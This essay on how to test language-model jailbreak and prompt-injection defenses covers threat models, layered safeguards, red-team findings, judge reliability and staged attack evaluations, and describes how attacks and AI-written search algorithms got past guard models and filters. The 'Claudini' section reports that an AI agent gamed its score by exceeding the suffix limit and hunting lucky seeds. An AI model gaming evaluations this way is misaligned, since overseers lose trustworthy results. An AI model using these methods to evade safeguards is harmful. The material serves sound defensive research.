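Some researchers would restrict the threat model instead. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts an attack only if its text looks natural enough, as measured by an N-gram model built from counts of short runs of tokens in a large collection of text. With runs of two tokens, "of the" is very ordinary and adds little perplexity, while a pair that almost never occurs in the collection raises it sharply. Perplexity from a neural language model depends on which model computes it, whereas N-gram perplexity applies the same standard to attacks on any model. It is also quick to compute, and an evaluator can see which runs of tokens made a prompt look strange. On Llama-2-7B, the most effective attacks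 tended to have far higher N-gram perplexity than real text, so a limit on perplexity would rule out many of them.

Attackers will ignore a limit that the operator doesn't enforce. If the operator blocks every prompt above the limit, then $J(F(x')) = 1$ for those prompts, and the minimum in the definition of worst-case robustness depends only on prompts below the limit. The restricted and unrestricted threat models then give the same score for the defended system. Without enforcement, a good score under the restricted threat model applies only to attackers who happen to write natural-looking text. Enforcement also blocks some harmless prompts that look odd, and it may not be enough, as the I²-GCG results for the perplexity filter showed.

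### What a deployed service adds

The I²-GCG experiment tested one defense at a time, with no limit on queries and no penalty for failed attempts. A commercial service can have many more safeguards. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse harmful requests. For higher-risk uses, classifiers also monitor the model's internal activations as it writes and can pause the response while another check determines whether to block it. A fast classifier scans conversations for biological, chemical and cybersecurity topics and passes anything relevant to a slower reasoning model, which can block the response. Accounts that trigger these systems too often may face review, stricter settings or a ban. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users.

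These measures make searching much harder. The full I²-GCG search scores up to 256,000 candidates per request. That would take about three days at one per second through a public service, and many services don't return the probabilities the search needs. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues uses at most 800 tries, but each try leaves a record. If a service flagged every try and banned an account after ten flags, the attacker would need up to 80 accounts.

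Serious misuse usually takes more than one answer. OpenAI writes in its system card for GPT-5.6 that it is less concerned about a single response that gets past one layer of safeguards, because a person trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help. It also says that real assistance with cyberattacks takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs a separate jailbreak.

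How much a score near zero matters for a deployed system depends on what happens after an exchange fails. If each exchange has a 90% chance of getting through and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing 50 in a row is about 0.5%. If the attacker can retry, the same 50 exchanges take about 56 tries. The number of tries grows exponentially with the number of exchanges only if failures lead to bans or something similar. Universal jailbreaks, which work unchanged on many different requests, also remove this obstacle, so OpenAI concentrates on blocking them.

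Layered defenses help most when the layers fail independently. Three independent layers that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss only one in 8,000. A determined attacker can undo much of this advantage. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) showed this with an open pipeline that checks both prompts and responses. The pipeline cut attack success to 0% on a set of catastrophic-misuse requests, but a staged attack then reached 71% without access to the internals.

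### How layered safeguards held up in testing

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined, though finding one now takes longer for some models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that his red team broke one model in about ten minutes with a known public attack and needed more than seven hours for another released six months later. Protection can also be stronger for some kinds of content than for others. On a single model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful content. Davies saw much less progress in protecting models whose weights attackers can change.

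In 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it fixed the ones the institute reported.

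*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares models from different companies. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model, 500 of them with expert guidance. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as biology or cybersecurity.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
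|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | above $14,200 |

FAR.AI credits the two strong results to several independent layers of protection. But a zero here, like any other failed attack, doesn't rule out a stronger attack succeeding. FAR.AI left out more complex and expensive attacks, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak has since gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The $14,200 is a minimum cost only for someone using FAR.AI's own tools.

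OpenAI reports stronger results for GPT-6 Astra. Without the outer layers, the model refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On high-risk biology prompts the figures were 97.3% and 5.8%, but attacking models had written those prompts to break earlier OpenAI models, which exaggerates the improvement. The outside evaluator SecureBio found that, with the safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

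Four private red teams could see which layer had blocked them but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI also ran an automated search in which running Astra alone took an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class chips. Its searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind. Its stated aim is to make them slow and laborious to find, which is a weaker but more achievable goal than worst-case robustness.

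Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1 and says it deliberately set the classifiers to block some harmless uses too.

### Whether the answer would help anyone

An attack can get past a safeguard without producing anything dangerous. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, a judge model counted 62.3% of responses to encoded requests as harmful, but rated only 7.1% as fully harmful and the rest as partially harmful. A simpler judge in the same study used a list of refusal phrases, as Chen and colleagues did. At least 80 of the 472 responses it counted as successful attacks were refusals that it missed because the list had straight apostrophes and the models had written curly ones.

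In June 2026, the US Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed about how much a narrow jailbreak matters. F5 (2026), a security company, reports that Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify a few known software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Commerce Department then issued an order that in effect shut the model down for everyone. Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak, of a kind that affects every deployed model, shouldn't lead to a recall. Commerce lifted the order after 18 days. The model returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also flags some legitimate coding requests.

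Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much the output adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks the technique works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. If the output adds nothing to existing tools, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been rated severe, but the same output today would be rated zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

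Most of the I²-GCG breaks would probably rate near the bottom of such a scale. Vicuna-7B and the two Llama models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and anyone can download comparable models without safety training. The same search would be far more dangerous against a model that can find unknown software flaws by itself, if an attacker obtained its weights.

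## How should a defense be tested when attackers will keep getting stronger?

Testers should attack a defense as hard as they can, report what the attackers knew and what resources they used, and treat the score as provisional. The score is an upper bound on worst-case robustness, and a new attack can lower it but not raise it, because a request counts as broken once any attack succeeds on it. The score can rise only if someone finds that some of those successes weren't real. In-context defense on Llama-2 had a measured robustness of 80% in 2023 and 0% when Chen and colleagues attacked it with a better search.

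An attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that none does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* described this asymmetry in 2018, after a wave of image-classifier defenses had failed.

### Lessons from image classifiers

That study examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers claimed, without proof, that the defenses withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they deprived the attacker's search of a useful signal without removing the inputs that fool the classifier. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One of the six resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible", but an attack that averaged over the choices cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero. The remaining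 two defenses used adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove their designers' claims.

Researchers responded by testing their defenses against adaptive attacks. Almost no defense papers did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then picked 13 recent defenses from top conferences and got past all of them, finding that most added no robustness.

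The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others had minimized a loss that was a poor measure of attack success, so even minimizing it perfectly might not have fooled the classifier. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, but each needed its own tuning. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

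The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist for catching faulty attacks. Several of its checks also work for language models:

| Check | Sign of a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| Switch the defense off | The attack still fails on a model that others have broken |
| Double the number of steps | Success rises, so the first run was too short |
| Let the attacker change more tokens | Success falls |
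| Attack a defense that others have already broken | The attack fails there too |
| Fix the random draws of a randomized defense | The attack fails although nothing varies |

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, since a useless defense could pass every item. At least one item needs changing for text. They expect attacks that use gradients to beat those that don't, and treat the reverse as a sign that the defense masks its gradients. But with language models the gradient is only a rough guide to which token to try next, and I²-GCG did better without it.

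Nasr and colleagues think language-model researchers have forgotten most of this. Many papers test a defense on a fixed list of old jailbreaks or run unmodified GCG against it. They consider this worse than what image researchers did a decade ago.

### AI agents that write attacks

*Claudini* (2026) tested how much of an attacker's work AI agents can now do. The researchers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it the code and results of 33 published attacks, and a program that scored new attacks under a fixed limit on computation. The agent repeatedly read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm that, like GCG, searches for attack prompts, and ran it to see how it scored. The researchers then ran the finished algorithms on cases the agent hadn't seen.

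The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, OpenAI's open-weight guard model. An attack succeeded if the model labeled a harmful request as safe after the attacker added a 30-token suffix. The agent developed its algorithms on a single request with a small compute limit, which kept each experiment short. The researchers then tested the algorithms on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with 300 times as much computation per attack.

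The best earlier method, I-GCG (not the attack of the same name by Jia and colleagues), succeeded on 47.5% of the 40 requests. Two independent runs of the agent produced algorithms that succeeded on 75% and 80%. The earlier method had a lower loss than the agent's best algorithm on the training request (0.02 compared with 0.13) but a higher loss on the new requests (0.91 compared with 0.23).

The gap of 13 requests out of 40 is probably not due to chance, but the comparison slightly favors the agent because the researchers reported each run's highest-scoring algorithm on the 40 test requests, and each run produced more candidates than the 33 earlier methods. This bias doesn't affect the upper bound on the safeguard's robustness, which is 20% on these requests.

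In the second experiment, the agent developed its algorithms by trying to make three small models output ten random tokens, without seeing any harmful requests or the target model. The researchers then ran the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model trained to resist prompt injection, with 50 harmless tasks. The attacker's text was in the untrusted data and had to make the model print a fixed word. The best earlier method succeeded on 82% of the tasks, even after the researchers had tuned its settings automatically. The best algorithm from Claude succeeded on all 50, as did the best one from Kimi K2.6, another AI model they tried as the agent. Printing a fixed word is an easier goal than making an agent take a harmful action, but Nasr and colleagues' search attack had already made Meta-SecAlign take harmful actions without access to its weights.

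Most of the gains came from combining known methods and adjusting their settings. The 80% algorithm, for example, added an escape step to the merged swaps of Jia and colleagues. Whenever the search stalls, this step changes a few tokens, searches briefly from there and keeps the result if it is better. Such steps were the main new ideas. When the researchers removed the library and left the agent only GCG and internet access, its best training loss on the random-token task was 2.12 instead of 0.12.

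Late in one run against the safeguard, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the score. It used a longer suffix than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random seeds and started each search from the best suffix of the previous one. The training loss fell sharply, but results on held-out requests showed that this improvement was not real. GPT-5.5, a third model the researchers tried, noticed within eight attempts that it could put the target text into its starting suffix.

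I²-GCG also uses warm starts, which are legitimate for finding an upper bound on robustness. *Claudini* compared algorithms at equal compute, and warm starts distort that comparison.

These results only partly contradict Tramèr and colleagues. The agents built better search algorithms, but people had already chosen which part of the system to attack and what the loss should measure. Tramèr and colleagues found that defense papers often got those choices wrong, and a better optimizer doesn't correct them. The GCG variants that ignored a perplexity filter all failed against it, however well they searched. *Claudini* cites AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 test in which agents had to break image defenses by themselves, and the best agents broke 21% of the real-world defenses. Agents have improved since then, so they may soon be able to make these choices well themselves.

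*Claudini* argues that surviving such agent-written attacks should be the minimum for any credible claim of robustness, and it treats its own results as a lower bound on what agents can do. That minimum seems right, but passing would be much weaker evidence than failing, especially for a defense trained on the attacks the paper released.

### People and automated search

People still find attacks that automated search misses. Nasr and colleagues ran a red-teaming competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the team's automated search attacked the same 29 scenarios, each of which paired an agent task with a model and usually a defense. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while at least one participant succeeded in every one.

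The comparison favors the people because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario, while the search ran once, for at most 800 tries. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So the search was about as good as a strong individual, but the people as a group did better than either. Running the search repeatedly would narrow its gap with the group, because its results vary a lot.

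The participants were also at a disadvantage because they saw made-up model names and didn't know whether a defense was present. Nasr and colleagues advise companies to tell human testers everything about the defenses.

In tests with human attackers, worst-case robustness depends on whether anyone succeeds, not on how many submissions fail. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded when there was no defense and 0.4% succeeded against MELON, the defense that runs an agent twice and compares its actions. Despite this 96% reduction, participants still found 69 successful injections against MELON across the models tested. Having many beginners among the participants also lowers the success rate per submission without making the system any safer.

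Nasr and colleagues call gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text. They used GCG on only one of the 12 defenses they tested, where it did almost as well as reinforcement learning. The I²-GCG and *Claudini* results show that carefully built white-box search can be very strong. Off-the-shelf versions often aren't, so a tester who has the weights should still run attacks that don't need them.

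### Setting up the attack

A credible test begins with the threat model, because that determines what counts as a break. For a language model, the threat model should state how many tokens the attacker may add and where, whether the attack is one message or a conversation, and whether the attacker sees the hidden instructions, the filter's scores and the model's probabilities. It should limit what the attacker may submit but not how the attacker searches. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000.

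The attack should cover the whole defended system, because a broken defense looked 92% robust when I²-GCG's search left out the perplexity filter. The attack's loss must also track whether it succeeds, as Derya and Sunar found when they attacked JBShield.

A defense should be tested with more than one kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that running several near-identical attacks adds little, so a test with GCG and four of its descendants has tried only one idea. A suffix search, a language model that rewrites the request, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning and a few experienced people would cover much more. Testers should then pool the results for each request.

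A fixed library of old attacks is still useful as a first test. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses 30 reproduced attacks of different types and ranks them before each request, partly by how often each has worked so far. A system needs the more demanding adaptive attacks only if it withstands the old ones.

### Success against budget

A single score doesn't show how much the result depends on the attacker's effort. Against the perplexity filter, I²-GCG failed in 12% of cases after 100 steps, but in under 1% after the full attack of up to 500 steps. Plotting the attack's success rate against the number of steps, tries or dollars shows whether it was still rising when testing stopped.

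A flat curve is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the search may have gotten stuck. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 tries, but they expect that restarting it would break more scenarios. Evaluators should therefore plot several independent runs and their combined result.

The end of the curve gives the tightest upper bound on worst-case robustness. The rest shows how much effort an attack takes, which matters if the operator can ban accounts or limit queries.

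### Checking the judge

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* compared automatic judges with human labels. The refusal-phrase judge agreed with the human labels about 80% of the time and had a false positive rate of 23%. If this judge were used once per request on a defense that never failed, the measured attack success rate would be 23%.

Judges based on language models also miss harmful responses. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked judges against 596 human-labeled responses, measuring precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful responses that the judge flags). A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models had similar or better precision, between 0.81 and 0.94, but recall between only 0.06 and 0.65. If half of a set of responses were harmful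 and these figures held, the classifier would give an attack success rate of 58%, while the chat model with the lowest recall would give 3% or 4%.

Attacks make automatic judges even less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 responses to attacks that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 (22%) of them harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful, but it also reports that more harmful ratings were rarer, which fits the counts.) The labelers rated whether the model was trying to comply, not whether its instructions would work, so even fewer responses would have been useful to an attacker.

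Longer searches produce more of these errors, and one attack in that study tries up to 10,000 variants of each request. The suggested correction is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision. If an attack reports 90% success and people confirm 60% of a sample of its successes, the corrected rate is 54%, and measured robustness rises from 10% to 46%. The sample must come from the same attack on the same system, because a judge's precision can change with either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that evaluations are more reliable if the attack continues until the judge has flagged several responses to the same request.

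When a test has only a few hundred requests, people can simply read every response that the judge counts as a success.

### Harmless requests and released code

Testers should also report the false refusal rate, with and without the defense, at the same filter cut-offs that the attackers faced. Otherwise the designer can use a strict cut-off for the security test and a lenient one for the usability test.

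A defense's results on one model may not carry over to another. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, Spotlighting barely changed the share of tasks an agent completed on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but cut it from 57% to 39% on Llama-3.3-70B. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also recommends reporting the delay and computation each defense adds and the exact model version.

Finally, other people need to be able to attack the system. In 2018, the team that broke the ICLR defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to release the exact model they evaluated, with a single command that runs the full defense on an input. For language models, Nasr and colleagues also ask for an interface where people can type in prompts and see the results.

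### A properly worded result

Suppose that a company puts a safety prompt and an input filter around an open model. It tests the system on 400 harmful requests and lets the attacker add up to 100 tokens to the end of each. Each stage of the test attacks only the requests that survived the earlier stages:

| Stage | Requests broken so far | Measured robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreaks, unchanged | 24 | 94% |
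| Search guided by a language model, 800 tries, three runs | 180 | 55% |
| Suffix search through the whole system, 100 steps | 232 | 42% |
| Same search, up to 500 steps | 268 | 33% |
| Six human testers who know the defense | 304 | 24% |
| After people read every success and reject 16 | 288 | 28% |

The company could truthfully announce that its defense stopped 94% of published jailbreaks. A better statement would be:

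> An attacker who knew every part of version 1.2 (model, safety prompt, filter and cut-off) and could add up to 100 tokens to the end of each request succeeded on 288 of 400 requests, so worst-case robustness on these requests is at most 28%. The suffix search was still finding new successful attacks when it reached its limit of 500 steps, so a longer search would probably lower this figure. With the defense off, the same attacks succeeded on 392 requests. With the defense on, the system refused 3% of 1,000 ordinary requests and 19% of 200 harmless requests on sensitive topics, compared with 1% and 8% with it off. The code, the cut-off and the list of requests are public.

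The 28% has a sampling error, with a 95% interval of about 24% to 33% for similar requests under the same attacks. That interval doesn't account for untried attacks, and the true worst-case robustness could be zero. Only a certificate could provide a lower bound above zero.

The statement is also easy to prove wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends such claims, which specify a score, a limit on the attacker's changes and what the attacker knows. If anyone breaks a 289th request within 100 tokens, the bound falls and the company can update the figure.

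### What it costs

White-box testing is slow but manageable for small models. At the speed that Chen and colleagues measured, a 500-step suffix search on all 400 requests would take about 15 days on one data-center chip. The staged test would take less than seven days, because the defense would have failed on 180 requests before the search began and on another 52 by the end of its first 100 steps.

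AI agents are also making attack expertise cheaper. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own attack program. For under $120, the agent found strategies that worked on models from five families. It did best when it could write new programs, worse when it could only choose from a library, and worst when it could only adjust settings. Defenders should therefore expect attackers to change their methods as well as their prompts.

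Testing large models is still expensive, and so is running human competitions. A research group that can't afford either can still make a smaller claim, for example that its defense stops a named set of fixed attacks but has not been tested against adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues also recommend that academics spend some time trying to break their own defenses by hand, since the designer often knows best where a defense is weak.

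### Whether defenders can ever finish

A designer can meet this standard even though someone can always ask for one more attack, because it doesn't require proof that no attack exists. It requires the designer to state the claim, test it with serious attacks, publish the attack budget and make the system easy for others to test. After that, much of the work falls to other researchers, though few of them do it. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated earlier defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

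Some defenses do hold up. Adversarial training for image classifiers survived the 2018 attacks, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts it among the defenses that withstand adaptive tests. It scales poorly to larger models, protects only against the kind of image change used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. But researchers know these limits because others tested it thoroughly.

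### Publishing attacks

Strong tests produce strong attacks that someone could misuse. Nasr and colleagues argue that keeping these attacks secret would be more dangerous, because companies would keep deploying defenses that only appear to work. *Claudini* releases all of its algorithms and argues that they have little potential for serious misuse, because they need access to the target's gradients and aren't a large advance over earlier attacks.

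The need for gradients limits attackers less than it might seem, because they can search offline against a public guard model such as GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. A better argument for publishing attacks is that the weaknesses exist either way, but this supports publishing the method and success rates more than working prompts against a particular product. Other researchers need the algorithm and code to check a result, but they rarely need a finished prompt that gets weapons questions past a named safeguard.

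Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all 13 defenses before submitting their paper and offered to share code or examples. The designers of 12 confirmed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the remaining one never replied. For a deployed system, the same notice would also give the operator time to add protections before the attack becomes public.
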